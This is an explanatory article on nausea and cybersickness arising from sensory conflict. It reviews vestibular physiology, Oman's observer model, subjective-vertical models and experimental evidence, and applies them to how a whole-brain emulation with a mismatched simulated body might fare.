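# Nausea and Cybersickness from Sensory Conflict in Virtual Embodiment

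## Nausea, balance and simulated bodies: the basics

A person who sits still while a virtual reality headset shows a roller coaster ride often begins to feel sick within a few minutes. This is part of cybersickness, the nausea, disorientation and eye strain that virtual reality causes, and it is closely related to seasickness. In *Effects of visual flow direction on signs and symptoms of cybersickness*, Mazloumi Gavgani, Hodgson and Nalivaiko (2017) put twelve healthy volunteers through such a ride for up to fifteen minutes, letting them stop whenever they wanted. The volunteers kept their heads as still as they could and rated their nausea every minute from zero to ten, where ten meant being about to vomit. All of them felt some nausea and stopped early, after an average of five minutes when the ride faced forward and about six when it faced backward.

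That study was small and used an early headset, and the researchers chose the ride because it had made people sick before, so it shows a worse case than is typical. In *Physiological Markers of Cybersickness in Virtual Reality*, Brown, Hendrickson and colleagues (2026) ran a gentler test, in which twenty seated people rode a virtual roller coaster for five minutes and rated their sickness every thirty seconds. Ratings were clearly above the resting level in six of the ten half-minute periods. The other four periods were calmer stretches, such as the slow climb up a hill, so the sickness seems to have followed the motion on the display quite closely.

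Nothing had poisoned or injured these people. The usual explanation is that their eyes signalled motion while their inner ears and muscles did not. A similar mismatch could arise in a whole-brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's structure closely enough to reproduce its function. All of its sensory signals would come from software or machinery and might conflict with each other. Nobody has built a human emulation, so any prediction about how one would fare has to start from what happens in people and animals.

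### What nausea is

Nausea is the unpleasant feeling of being about to vomit. Vomiting is a reflex that forcefully empties the stomach through the mouth. The two usually occur together, but Zhong, Shahbaz and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanisms of Nausea and Vomiting*, note that people can have severe nausea without vomiting and, less often, vomit without nausea. They say that the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, controls vomiting, while the feeling of nausea probably arises higher up, in regions such as the cerebral cortex. An emulation without a stomach would have nothing to vomit, but that alone would not tell us whether it could feel nauseated.

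Dizziness is distinct from nausea. The questionnaire that Mazloumi Gavgani and colleagues gave their volunteers groups the symptoms of motion sickness into four clusters. The gastrointestinal cluster includes nausea and stomach awareness, while the central cluster includes dizziness, disorientation and the sensation of spinning. The other two cover sweating and feeling hot, and drowsiness and irritability. After the forward ride, the gastrointestinal and central scores were close, at 0.52 and 0.56. A person can easily have both complaints at once, so a single total for "sickness" may not show how much of it is nausea.

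Pain needs more care, because one part of the question about emulations turns on it. Nociception is the detection and signalling of actual or threatened tissue damage, which normally leads to pain. Analgesia is the reduction of pain, either by drugs or by interrupting the pathways that carry pain signals. Nausea does not need nociception to get started. Zhong and colleagues list five kinds of trigger:

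- toxins or microbes in the gut
- toxins, drugs or microbes that reach the brainstem through the blood
- disease of the gut or other organs
- emotions and thoughts
- disturbance of the brain's balance centres, as in motion sickness

Some of these can involve damaged tissue, but the last can occur without it. The seated rider's ears are healthy and send the ordinary signals of a person sitting in a chair.

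*Sensory signals for nausea* (Hu, Loureiro and Zhang, 2025), a review that draws largely on animal experiments, reports that cutting the vagus nerve's branches to the gut abolishes the response to several swallowed toxins but not to motion. Motion sickness therefore does not depend on that nerve's signals from the gut. The operation leaves other gut nerves intact, so it cannot rule out a contribution from them, but the review concludes that motion acts mainly through the balance system.

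Painkillers could still affect motion-induced nausea, because pain and nausea may interact further along in the brain and opioid painkillers can cause nausea. Nausea can also be severe without any damage to the body. *Chronic unexplained nausea in adults* describes a symptom that ranges from uncomfortable to agonizing, and many people endure it for long periods without ever vomiting.

### The balance organs

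The vestibular system consists of the balance organs of the inner ear and the brain regions that process their signals. Each ear has five of these organs: three semicircular canals and two otolith organs.

The canals sense rotation. They sit roughly at right angles to one another, so together they detect nodding, tipping the head toward a shoulder, turning it from side to side, and any mixture of these. When the head starts to turn, the fluid inside a canal lags behind the canal wall and bends the fine hairs of the sensory cells. Bending the hairs one way excites the cells, and bending them the other way inhibits them. If the rotation continues at a steady speed, the fluid catches up and the signal fades, which is one reason the canals sense long, smooth turns poorly.

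The otolith organs sense linear acceleration, meaning a change of speed or direction along a line. Their hair cells reach into a jelly-like layer topped with tiny calcium carbonate crystals. If the head speeds up, the heavy layer lags and bends the hairs. Gravity also pulls on the crystals, so tilting the head bends the hairs too. *The otolith vermis* compares the arrangement to a pendulum fixed to the head, which swings the same way whether the head tips or accelerates.

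Carriot, Mackrous and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward a neuroergonomic understanding of spatial disorientation* that the otoliths respond to the vector sum of gravity and the inertial acceleration that comes from moving. Many different combinations of tilt and movement give the same sum, so even a better sensor of this type could not tell them apart. In a level aircraft that accelerates forward at *a*, with gravity at *g*, the combined force leans back from the vertical by an angle α, where tan α = *a*/*g*. At 3 metres per second squared, α is about 17 degrees, and the force has the same direction as in a nose-up tilt of 17 degrees. A pilot in cloud or darkness, with no visible horizon, may feel that tilt and push the nose down, which can add speed and strengthen the illusion.

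On the ground, people rarely make this mistake, because the canals detect the rotation in a real tilt and the eyes can usually find something upright.

### Why a resting nerve is not silent

The nerve fibres from the balance organs to the brainstem fire constantly, even when the head is still. In macaque monkeys the rate is about 100 impulses a second, according to Wiboonsaksakul, Leavitt Brown and Cullen (2024), in *Restoring vestibular function during natural self-motion*. Individual fibres vary widely. *Neural substrates, dynamics and thresholds of galvanic vestibular stimulation* reports averages of 111 and 96 impulses a second for the two main types of canal fibre in monkeys, and 79 and 62 for the corresponding otolith fibres. Researchers do not have equivalent recordings from people.

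Because each fibre fires constantly, it can signal turns in two directions, firing above its resting rate for one and below it for the other. The two ears are mirror images, so they work as a push-pull pair. When the head turns to the right, firing rises in the right vestibular nerve and falls in the left. The signals meet in the vestibular nuclei, the brainstem cell groups that first receive them, where fibres cross between the two sides. Activity on the two sides is balanced when the head is at rest.

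Silence in one nerve therefore looks to the brain more like a strong turn toward the opposite side than like no movement. Vestibular implants raise a similar problem. They replace lost balance function by stimulating the nerve electrically, usually in one ear only, and they have to supply an artificial resting rate before they can signal any motion. Even a constant signal can mislead the brain if it is used to a different one. Wiboonsaksakul and colleagues report that switching on this baseline at first creates an imbalance, although the patient has not moved. Patients take about half an hour to adjust, and rhesus monkeys about three hours.

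### Vision and the neck

Vision contributes cues from the horizon, familiar landmarks and the streaming of the scene across the eye as a person moves. Streaming alone can produce vection, the feeling of moving when only the scene moves. All twelve volunteers on the virtual roller coaster reported vection.

Proprioception is the sense of the position and movement of one's own body parts. It relies mostly on muscle spindles, which are stretch sensors inside the muscles, and to a lesser extent on the skin and joints. The neck is especially important for balance because the vestibular organs sit in the head. The canals give the same signal when a person turns their head to the right on a still trunk as when they sit facing forward on a swivel chair that turns to the right at the same speed. *Neck Proprioception Shapes Body Orientation and Perception of Motion* explains that signals from the neck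 distinguish the two cases, since the neck twists only in the first. Neck sensors register where the head is relative to the trunk but not how the head is moving through space, so the brain needs both the neck and canal signals.

In the roller coaster case, the display shows drops, climbs and sharp bends, but the canals stay near their resting rates, the otoliths register only steady gravity, and the neck registers a head that is barely moving. Mazloumi Gavgani and colleagues attribute the sickness to this mismatch between the accelerations on the display and the lack of response from the balance organs. They doubt that the volunteers' small head movements added much, because the headset shifted the picture to match them.

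A disagreement between two senses is an intersensory mismatch. Sensory conflict, strictly defined, is the difference between the sensory signals the brain receives and those it predicted.

### An emulated brain and its simulated body

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, give the standard description of brain emulation as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. A simulation only has to match the brain's outward results, whereas an emulation also has to reproduce their internal causes. For example, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, note that a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style without containing any of the brain processes behind it. The distinction matters for nausea because a simulation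 could output the words "I feel sick" just because people write such things, while an emulation would have to arrive at them through the same steps as a living brain, starting from its vestibular signals.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away. Zanichelli and colleagues describe whole-brain models of the fruit fly that reproduce some known circuit activity, but no one has yet recorded every impulse from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Most current models also leave out neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that changes how neurons respond.

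An emulated brain would not need oxygen or food, but Linssen and Lemmens (2016) argue in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* that an emulated person would still need a body of some kind. Their reason is that much of the brain deals with sensing and moving, and these parts are too densely connected to the parts that plan and reason for the two to be cleanly separated. The anatomy may not fully support this conclusion, since a brain could perhaps run for a while without its inputs, but their absence would still affect it. People who lose the function of both inner ears suffer dizziness, blurred vision and unsteadiness, and an emulation without vestibular input might well have similar symptoms.

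A simulated body is the software that supplies an emulated brain with sensory input and bodily chemistry and carries out its motor commands. It begins where the scan ends, so if the scan stops at the vestibular nerve, the software has to produce the firing of every fibre in that nerve, including its resting rate. This is possible in principle because, as Linssen and Lemmens point out, a brain never has direct contact with light or movement. It receives only patterns of nerve impulses, whatever their source. They also describe using a robot as the body, with its sensors providing the signals. Zanichelli and colleagues add that the emulated brain may also need hormones and other chemical signals from the body.

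A headset replaces what a person sees and hears, but the canals, otoliths, neck muscles and stomach go on sending signals from a real body in a real chair. The designer of a roller coaster game cannot change those signals, whereas the designer of an emulation's simulated body could in principle make the inner ear's signals match the eyes' on every bend. The same control allows errors that no headset could produce, such as gravity in the wrong direction or a left ear that lags behind the right. The volunteers on the virtual ride could also stop after five minutes and take the headset off, but an emulation could stop only if somebody had given it the means to do so.

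### The question

If someone runs an emulated human brain with a badly matched simulated body, the conflicting signals might cause nausea. The nausea might last, or the brain might get used to the new signals, as implant patients get used to an artificial resting rate. Whether analgesia would relieve the nausea matters in practice, because an operator who had blocked every pain pathway might assume that the emulation was comfortable.

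It is disputed whether a brain emulation would feel anything at all. *Replication Ethics* (2017) argues that a working emulation of a human brain is not necessarily conscious unless one accepts functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. Sandberg and Bostrom allow for the same doubt by reserving the term "mind emulation" for a brain emulation accurate enough to produce the experiences of a mind. Any claim that an emulation would suffer nausea therefore assumes that it can feel. An accurate emulation would reproduce the activity that accompanies nausea in a living brain whether or not it could feel, and a researcher could measure that activity, but the measurement alone would not show that anyone felt sick.

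## How the brain predicts motion and registers a conflict

In 1931 C. A. Claremont attributed seasickness to an "unaccustomed conflict between sensations normally combined in other ways". He meant sensations from the eyes, the balance organs and the body's own position sense, and the cause he proposed was close to a simple mismatch between the senses. Researchers defined sensory conflict as a failed prediction only later.

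*Brainstem processing of vestibular sensory exafference* (Oman and Cullen, 2014) traces the idea of sensory conflict from Claremont to a catalogue that James Reason and J. J. Brand published in 1975. The catalogue pairs vision with the senses that register bodily motion, and the semicircular canals with the otoliths. Within each pair, the two signals may contradict each other, or one may be present without the other. For example, a passenger reading in a moving car feels motion but sees a still page. A trainee in a motionless flight simulator has the opposite conflict, seeing motion without feeling it.

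Reason gave up this definition three years later. The senses respond at different speeds and code motion in different ways, so the brain cannot simply subtract one signal from another, and what counts as agreement depends on experience. During a long, steady turn in a swivel chair with the eyes open, for example, the canals' signal fades within seconds while the eyes keep signalling rotation. Bos (2007), in *Why cybersickness*, points out that this disagreement generally does not make people sick. Presumably the brain expects the canal signal to fade because it has done so in every long turn before.

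Reason also noted that people who stay in a sickening environment usually stop feeling ill, even though the signals from their eyes and inner ears conflict as much as they did at the start. The mismatch between the senses cannot by itself explain this recovery, so he concluded that the conflict that causes sickness is between present signals and those the brain has learned to expect from past experience.

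Reason's "neural mismatch" model proposed a mechanism for this, based on two earlier ideas. To explain how the brain tells a moving world from a moving eye, the physiologist Erich von Holst had proposed that each motor command leaves a copy of itself in the brain, which cancels the sensations the movement causes. Richard Held, who studied people wearing prism glasses, added a memory that links commands to their usual sensory results. Reason called this memory the "neural store". In his model, when the brain sends a command, it looks up the sensations that normally follow and subtracts them from the ones that arrive. Any difference causes sickness and, over time, changes the store.

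The model was only verbal, though. It did not specify how long a stored trace lasts or where it begins. It also did not explain why the brain would compute a mismatch, other than to cause sickness.

### Oman's observer

Charles Oman, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used control engineering to explain why the brain would compare expected and actual sensory signals. An autopilot's sensors measure the vehicle's position and speed badly or not at all, so engineers build in an "observer". This is a running calculation that estimates the vehicle's position and speed, predicts what the sensors should read if the estimate is right, and uses any difference to correct the estimate. In *A Heuristic Mathematical Model for the Dynamics of Sensory Conflict*, Oman (1982) proposed that the brain does the same for the body. The internal model, the brain's learned rule for predicting sensory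 signals, replaces Reason's store. It needs no recorded traces because it generates the expected signal anew at every moment.

For a person who decides to turn their head to the right, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The brain sends a command to the neck muscles and keeps an efference copy of it.
2. The internal model combines this copy with the current estimate of the body's state and predicts how the head will move.
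3. From the predicted movement it predicts what the canals, otoliths, eyes and neck will signal.
4. The brain subtracts the predicted signals from the ones that arrive, and the remainder is the sensory conflict.
5. The conflict corrects the estimate of how the head is moving, and the cycle starts again.

In the standard notation of control engineering, the whole loop fits on one line:

dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + K(y − Cx̂)

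The symbols mean:

- **x̂** ("x-hat") is the brain's estimate of the body's state, a list of quantities such as joint angles and the speed of the head. dx̂/dt is the rate at which the estimate changes.
- **A** describes how the state changes by itself, for instance when gravity pulls on a leaning body.
- **u** is the motor command, and **B** converts it into its expected effect on the body.
- **y** is the set of signals arriving from the senses.
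- **C** converts an estimated state into the signals that such a state should produce, so Cx̂ is the predicted signal.
- **K** sets how strongly each part of the conflict corrects the estimate. A noisy sense gets little weight.

The sensory conflict is c = y − Cx̂. Oman instead writes *m* for the command, *a* for the sensory signals and *S* for the sensor matrix. He uses *C* for the rule that turns intentions into commands, and "efference copy" for the predicted signal rather than the copied command.

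A, B and C in the equation belong to the internal model, and the real body has its own versions. The conflict stays small only while the two sets agree and nothing unexpected pushes the body. Even then it never quite reaches zero, because the senses are noisy. On Oman's account, some conflict is always present in ordinary life, and the brain has a reason to compute it because it helps people keep their balance when something jostles them.

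An outside force raises the conflict because no command preceded it. The observer model therefore explains why drivers seldom get carsick while their passengers do, because the driver's brain issued the command to turn the wheel and can predict the bend. The model also explains why slow up-and-down motion in the dark makes people sick, which was a problem for the older theory because no two senses obviously disagree. In the observer model, motion that the person could not predict is enough to cause a conflict.

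The other source of lasting conflict is a change in the body or the senses. Goggles that swap left and right alter the relation between a head turn and what the eyes signal, so the learned C is wrong. Weightlessness also makes the learned A wrong, because the body no longer behaves as it did under gravity. Oman mathematically defines what Held called "sensory rearrangement" as any situation in which the real A, B or C no longer matches the learned one. The conflict continues until the brain relearns the relation.

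A scanned brain would keep the A, B and C it learned in a biological body. The equation implies that if its simulated body moved or sensed differently, the result would be a lasting conflict like the one the goggles produce. Extending the human findings to emulations in this way assumes that the scan captured the internal model and that the emulation goes on using it as the original brain did.

### A small worked case

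One kind of conflict passes and another persists. To illustrate the first with invented numbers, suppose somebody spins a blindfolded person's chair at 30 degrees a second without warning. Assume that the canals measure speed perfectly and that K is 1 per second. The conflict starts at 30 degrees a second because the brain expected no rotation. It falls to about 11 after one second and 1.5 after three, as the brain's estimate approaches the true speed.

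When a person sits still while a headset shows the world turning at 30 degrees a second, the eyes signal rotation at that speed and the semicircular canals of the inner ear signal none. If the brain gives the two signals equal weight, its estimate settles at 15 degrees a second. The eyes then signal 15 more than predicted and the canals 15 less, and no change to the estimate can remove both errors.

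Visual motion alone can thus cause a conflict in the balance system, because the moving scene leads the brain to expect a signal from the semicircular canals that does not arrive. Oman suspected that most sickness from films and simulators arises in this indirect way. His main evidence was that people without working balance organs seem to be immune to motion sickness, and Bos adds that they are also immune to sickness from visual motion.

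The example is simplified, because the signal from real canals fades during a steady turn and an accurate C includes that fading. During a steady visual rotation, the brain would soon expect no signal from the canals and receive none, so the conflict would shrink and the feeling of turning would grow. This never lasts long on a virtual roller coaster, because the brain expects a new signal from the balance organs at every drop and bend.

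### From conflict to nausea

A sensory conflict can come and go within a second, but nausea takes minutes to build and can outlast its cause by hours, so something must link the two. Oman started from discomfort ratings that he and Otmar Bock had collected from volunteers wearing goggles that reversed left and right. The volunteers turned their heads toward targets about twice a second for several minutes, then closed their eyes and kept still, and repeated this several times. Each volunteer rated a moderate level of discomfort as 10 and other levels in proportion to it.

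During each bout of head turning, discomfort rose at an increasing rate. It fell during the rests, but each time to a slightly higher level than before. Most volunteers needed several hours to recover fully after taking off the goggles.

Oman's 1982 model reproduces this pattern with two "leaky" accumulators, which fill while there is conflict and drain when it stops. The model first squares the conflict to remove its sign, because turning clockwise makes people as sick as turning anticlockwise. The fast accumulator responds over one or two minutes and the slow one over perhaps thirty to sixty minutes. Discomfort begins only when the sum of the two levels passes a threshold.

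The threshold applies to the total in the buckets, so small everyday conflicts can drain away without anyone noticing. A person who starts out comfortable can move about freely for some time before feeling anything, but once the slow bucket is nearly full, even a brief movement pushes the total over the threshold. Other influences, such as anxiety, an irritated gut or an unpleasant smell, also raise the total.

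*Sensory Conflict in Motion Sickness* presents a later version of Oman's model, in which the output of the slow path multiplies the response of the fast path as well as adding to the total. The same head movement therefore produces more nausea in someone who is already ill. Oman made the change because the earlier equations failed to reproduce how quickly nausea rises and falls in very sick people. In his simulation, the fast path has a time constant of one minute, and the slow path has a time constant of ten minutes and about five times the gain. Ten minutes is hard to reconcile with recoveries that took hours, though Oman gives it as the lower end of a range.

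Because nausea lags behind the conflict that causes it by several minutes, a person who cuts back on movement in proportion to how sick they feel may do so too late to avoid vomiting. Oman suggests that it is safer to stop moving when symptoms reach a level known from experience to be tolerable, and to rest until they subside.

Oman chose the model's time constants so that its curves would resemble people's ratings, and they don't identify anything physical. He thought the slow path might involve a chemical messenger, mainly because it behaves like something that accumulates and leaks away, but a network of neurons could behave the same way. The model also leaves out the waves of nausea that very sick people describe and the relief that often follows vomiting.

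### The subjective vertical

Oman's conflict has a component for every sensory signal, and his equations do not determine which components matter most. Willem Bles, Jelte Bos and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO developed a much simpler theory in 1998. *Otolith signal processing and motion sickness*, one of the group's conference papers, argues that a single conflict, about the vertical, can account for all motion sickness. In the group's view, people get sick when the vertical that their senses indicate differs from the subjective vertical, the brain's own estimate of the direction of gravity, which it bases on experience.

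They singled out gravity because the otoliths respond to gravity and acceleration in the same way. Bos calculates that if the brain interpreted the whole signal as movement, a person sitting quietly in a chair might feel that they had travelled about 440 kilometres in five minutes.

One way to separate them relies on timing. Gravity is constant, while the accelerations of walking or running are brief or go back and forth. A slow average of the otolith signal therefore gives a fair estimate of gravity, and whatever is left over is movement. The average also has to follow the head as it turns, which gives the equation

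dg̃/dt = (f − g̃)/τ_g − ω × g̃

where g̃ is the sensed gravity, f the combined otolith signal, ω the speed and axis of the head's rotation, and τ_g a time constant of one to five seconds. The part (f − g̃)/τ_g drags the estimate toward whatever the otoliths currently signal. The part ω × g̃, a vector product, rotates the estimate to compensate for the head's own turning, so that a nod does not look like a shift in gravity.

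The timing method fails when an acceleration lasts too long. A person at the end of a centrifuge arm that has just reached a constant speed first feels movement, then gradually feels tilted, as the sustained force becomes part of the average and the brain interprets it as gravity. The same error makes an accelerating pilot feel the nose of the aircraft rise.

In the full model, the internal model has its own copy of this filter, and its estimate of vertical lags behind the sensed vertical. The conflict is the difference between them. Quick shaking hardly moves the filter's slow average, so it produces little conflict. Very slow motion also produces little, because the estimate can keep up. With a suitable time constant, the conflict peaks in between, at about 0.2 Hz (one cycle every five seconds), which is roughly the frequency at which motion makes the most people sick.

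The name "vertical" is slightly misleading, because the estimate has a length as well as a direction. A ship heaving straight up and down does not change the direction of gravity, so it can cause a conflict in this model only because the estimate's length can change as the ship rises and falls.

Bos and Bles (1998) report in *Modelling motion sickness and subjective vertical mismatch detailed for vertical motions* that the model produces the typical features of motion sickness whatever its parameter values, which supports the theory. The close numerical match to seasickness data is weaker evidence, because they adjusted the non-vestibular parameters to obtain it.

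### What a constant conflict predicts

The model's output is the percentage of people who vomit. To get there, it first passes the size of the conflict, *d*, through a function that levels off:

h = (d/b)² / (1 + (d/b)²)

Here *b* is the conflict at which h reaches one half. Well below *b*, doubling the conflict almost quadruples h, while far above *b* it changes very little. The model then feeds h through two identical leaky accumulators, one after the other. If the conflict starts suddenly and stays constant, the predicted percentage after a time *t* is

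P · h · [1 − e^(−t/τ)(1 + t/τ)]

where P is the largest percentage the model allows and τ is the time constant of each accumulator. As an illustration, take P as 85% and τ as 12 minutes. With a conflict equal to *b*, h is 0.5 and the highest possible result is 42.5%. After 12 minutes t/τ is 1, the bracket comes to 0.264 and the prediction is about 11%. After an hour t/τ is 5, the bracket comes to 0.96 and the prediction is about 41%.

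| Size of constant conflict | After 12 minutes | After 1 hour | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of *b* | 4.5% | 16% | 17% |
| Equal to *b* | 11% | 41% | 42.5% |
| Twice *b* | 18% | 65% | 68% |

These percentages describe a group and do not measure how ill any one person feels. A prediction of 41% means that about four people in ten would have vomited, but it does not show how sick the other six would feel. The figure would have no direct meaning for a single emulation with no stomach, although the sensory conflict it is based on might still be worth calculating.

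The curve stays at its plateau because the calculation holds *d* constant and the equations don't allow for the brain learning the new pattern of signals. If the brain adapted, *d* would shrink and the curve would eventually bend downward, so the plateau doesn't mean that the sickness would last indefinitely. The leak in the accumulators only keeps the curve from climbing without limit. The equations suit continuing exposure better than its aftermath. Once the motion stops, the predicted percentage of people who have vomited falls back toward zero, although the actual percentage can't fall.

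### How well the models fit

If sickness comes from errors in the brain's estimate of motion, one model should predict both what people feel their bodies doing and how sick they become. Kotian, Irmak and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The role of vision in sensory integration models for predicting motion perception*. They compared versions of the subjective vertical model with the multi-sensory observer model, which builds on other researchers' work on predicting perceived motion. The data came from laboratory experiments with rotating chairs, centrifuges and moving visual scenes, and from a study of car passengers.

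Kotian and colleagues conclude that no model yet predicts both sickness and perceived motion accurately. A subjective vertical model that included the visual speed of rotation estimated sickness well, but it got the perceived tilt wrong in a centrifuge and in two other standard illusions. The multi-sensory observer model reproduced perceived motion in every test, but it did not capture which frequencies of motion are most sickening or how much vision affects sickness.

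The multi-sensory observer model is inaccurate partly because it lets the direction of estimated gravity change but fixes its strength at 9.81 metres per second squared. When a seat moves straight up and down, nothing rotates, so the model treats the whole disturbance as acceleration. With its usual settings, it then calculates a conflict of one-fifth of the seat's acceleration at any frequency, whereas real passengers are far more sensitive to some frequencies than to others. Retuning does not solve the problem, because settings that improve the predictions of sickness tend to worsen the predictions of perceived motion, and vice versa.

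The subjective vertical model's success in predicting sickness from vertical motion should also be discounted somewhat, because its developers set its parameters to match measurements of that sickness. The car study was a harder test. Passengers became at least 1.83 times as sick when they could not see the vehicle's movement as when they could look outside, and a model has to include vision to account for that. Visual rotation strongly affected the predictions. Visual cues to which way is up, such as trees and walls, have so far not improved predictions of sickness.

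A model that predicts sickness well but gets perceived tilt wrong may contain a useful index of conflict without describing what the brain computes. The details also seem unsettled, judging by another model in the comparison. Earlier researchers had found that removing one integration step from the subjective vertical model made it much better at predicting perceived tilt in a centrifuge, but only without vision.

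These tests also covered only passive motion. Kotian and colleagues switched off the terms for self-generated motion, which was reasonable for passengers. But an emulation walking in a badly matched simulated body would depend on those terms, so a good fit to car journeys is weak evidence that the model would fit this case.

### The search for conflict neurons

If the brain computes a sensory conflict, some cells might carry that signal. Oman acknowledged that nobody had found a neuron that met the definition. He suggested that physiologists had lacked a precise description of what to look for, and that the few relevant experiments had concentrated on pathways that control eye movements. He thought the strongest evidence for a conflict signal was that the theory could account for so many forms of motion sickness. Stoffregen and Riccio, who connect motion sickness with unstable posture, objected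 in 1991 that every version of "conflict" remained an unproven abstraction.

There is a further difficulty, which Oman had raised himself. The observer equation can be rearranged as

dx̂/dt = (A − KC)x̂ + Bu + Ky

This gives the same estimate, but the subtraction y − Cx̂ is no longer a separate step. A brain wired this way would track its movements just as well without any cell that signals conflict. Oman argued that the brain must still compute the conflict explicitly, because people get motion sick and because they adapt. The argument from sickness is somewhat circular, since conflict was supposed to explain the sickness. The argument from adaptation is better, because the brain needs some measure of how wrong its internal model is in order to revise it.

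Better evidence came from rhesus monkeys, in which Kathleen Cullen and her colleagues recorded from "vestibular-only" neurons, cells in the vestibular nuclei that respond to head movement but not to eye position. They recorded while a turntable rotated the monkey's whole body, while the monkey turned its own head, and while both happened at once. The nerve fibres from the inner ear responded to the total movement of the head in all three cases. The vestibular-only neurons, often just one connection further into the brain, responded strongly to the turntable, but their response was on average 70% weaker for self-generated rotations and 61% weaker for self-generated movements in a straight line. When both kinds of movement happened together, the cells signalled mainly the part that the monkey had not produced.

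This looks much like y − Cx̂ for the balance organs. The cancellation also seems to depend on a prediction, because it works only when signals from the neck closely match those the motor command should have produced. If something interferes with the neck's movement, the cells respond as though the motion came from outside. Cullen's group found similar neurons in the fastigial nucleus, one of the cerebellum's output regions, which fits the idea that the cerebellum holds the internal model.

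Oman and Cullen propose that lasting activity in these neurons, or in the cells they connect to, stimulates nearby brainstem regions that control vomiting. This would explain why drivers are less prone to motion sickness than passengers, and why people don't get motion sick from running or jumping. The same neurons also help steady the head and body after an unexpected push, which would give the conflict signal an everyday function.

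The recordings showed what the cells respond to, but nobody had yet demonstrated that these particular cells project to the regions that produce nausea or vomiting. Oman and Cullen could only speculate that the neurons stay active during the long periods of altered sensation that make people ill.

If the observer account of the roller coaster is right, a moving scene in virtual reality should lead the brain to expect balance signals, and these neurons should respond when the signals don't arrive. Cullen's group showed monkeys moving stripes, which did not activate the canal-driven cells. This result does not rule the neurons out, because stripes are a much poorer stimulus than a roller coaster and the canals should fall silent during steady visual rotation anyway. The neurons remain a plausible source of seasickness and carsickness, but there is no direct evidence yet that they respond to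 the conflict a headset creates.

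## Which conflicts cause sickness, and the rival explanations

A steadily turning chair rarely makes a person sick if they sit upright and keep still, even though the signals from their eyes and semicircular canals soon conflict. If they start tipping their head, a few movements are usually enough to make them severely ill.

Lackner (2014) explains in *Motion sickness* that the head movements make the canals give false signals. Suppose the chair has been turning at 60 degrees a second long enough for the canal signals to fade, and the sitter tips their head back 30 degrees. The canals that sense side-to-side turning are now partly out of the plane of the spin, so they pick up only 52 degrees a second of it and signal the loss of 8 as a turn in the opposite direction. The canals that sense tipping toward a shoulder had picked up none of the spin and suddenly pick up 30 degrees a second. The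 head movement takes less than a second, but the false signals take much longer to fade, and meanwhile the sitter feels as if they are tumbling.

The otoliths contradict this feeling. If the head were really rolling sideways at 30 degrees a second, the direction of gravity relative to the head would change at the same rate, but the otoliths register a steady pull. Bos and his colleagues think this is why the movement is so sickening. They hold that people get sick only when gravity changes, or seems to change, relative to the head. On their account, turning in a chair about an upright axis should not cause sickness, because gravity stays the same relative to the head.

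Tilting the chair's axis tests the idea without any head movement. In *Motion sickness in migraine and vestibular disorders*, Murdin, Chamberlain and colleagues (2014) strapped people into a chair that turned at 72 degrees a second, then tilted its axis by 18 degrees. At a steady speed the canals return to their resting rates, as they would in an upright chair. The main difference is that the direction of gravity circles the head every five seconds. All twelve healthy volunteers developed at least early symptoms within twenty minutes. According to Bos, rotating people about a fully horizontal axis, as if on a spit, is also far more sickening than rotating them about an upright one.

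Nine astronauts on the Skylab missions of the 1970s repeated the head-tilting test in weightlessness. They had been highly susceptible on the ground, but none got sick from it in space. The tests began on the sixth day or later, so the astronauts might already have adapted. Lackner and Ashton Graybiel therefore repeated the experiment with blindfolded volunteers in an aircraft that alternated between weightlessness and doubled gravity. The head movements became less sickening as soon as weightlessness began, and were much worse than normal at double gravity. The canals work the same way at any strength of gravity, so their false signals alone can't account for the difference.

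Gravity clearly matters, but the conflict may not be specifically about the vertical. Lackner proposes that in weightlessness, the brain stops adding up canal signals into a sense of having turned. When he and a colleague rotated blindfolded volunteers in weightlessness, the volunteers felt a slight tug at the start but no turn after it. On the ground, they could accurately judge how far they had turned. Without a feeling of tumbling, the otolith signals would have little to conflict with.

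Animal experiments suggest that this kind of sickness depends on both types of balance organ, the otoliths and the semicircular canals. Maruta (2024), in *On labyrinthine function loss, motion sickness immunity, and velocity storage*, describes squirrel monkeys that became immune to sickness in a rotating cage after losing the function of either type.

### Control and experience

The astronauts got sick in their first days in orbit from moving their heads and bodies. These movements were voluntary, as were those of the people tipping their heads in the rotating chair. Voluntary movement therefore protects people only if the brain can predict what the movement will feel like. The brain can't do this at first in orbit, because tilting the head no longer changes the pull on the otoliths.

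Drivers' resistance to carsickness fits this account, but a real car is a poor test because the driver also watches the road and can brace for each bend. Oman and Cullen note that drivers of virtual cars are also less prone to sickness than their passengers. Neither is physically moving, so differences in jolts can't explain that result.

Pilots provide a better test of the role of experience. In simulators, experienced pilots get sick more easily than trainees. Both see the same moving picture from the same kind of cockpit, so the mismatch between their senses should be about the same. But experienced pilots have learned much more precisely how a real aircraft would feel at each moment, so the simulator violates more of their expectations. A theory based only on disagreement between the senses does not obviously explain this difference.

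Bos adds that babies never get motion sick until they start learning to walk, presumably because they have not yet built an internal model of their own movement. Blind people can also get motion sick, so vision isn't required.

### People without working balance organs

In the 1960s, the United States Navy tested whether people could get seasick without working balance organs. Kennedy, Graybiel and colleagues (1965), in *Symptomatology Under Storm Conditions in the North Atlantic in Control Subjects*, took ten men without useful balance function and twenty healthy men by ship from Nova Scotia to the island of St. Pierre. The sea was calm, so they waited ashore for a storm and sailed back through waves they estimated at 40 feet. Fifteen of the healthy men vomited and the other five felt moderately or severely ill, even though nine of the twenty had a history of high resistance to motion sickness.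 Some of the experimenters became too ill to take the planned measurements.

None of the ten men without balance function developed typical seasickness. One reported gas in his stomach, and another wrote "slight nausea" but later described it as "cerebral" rather than gastrointestinal. The men also grew drowsy, which can be a sign of motion sickness, but by then it was after two in the morning. They were extremely anxious during the first evening, so fear alone doesn't seem enough to cause seasickness.

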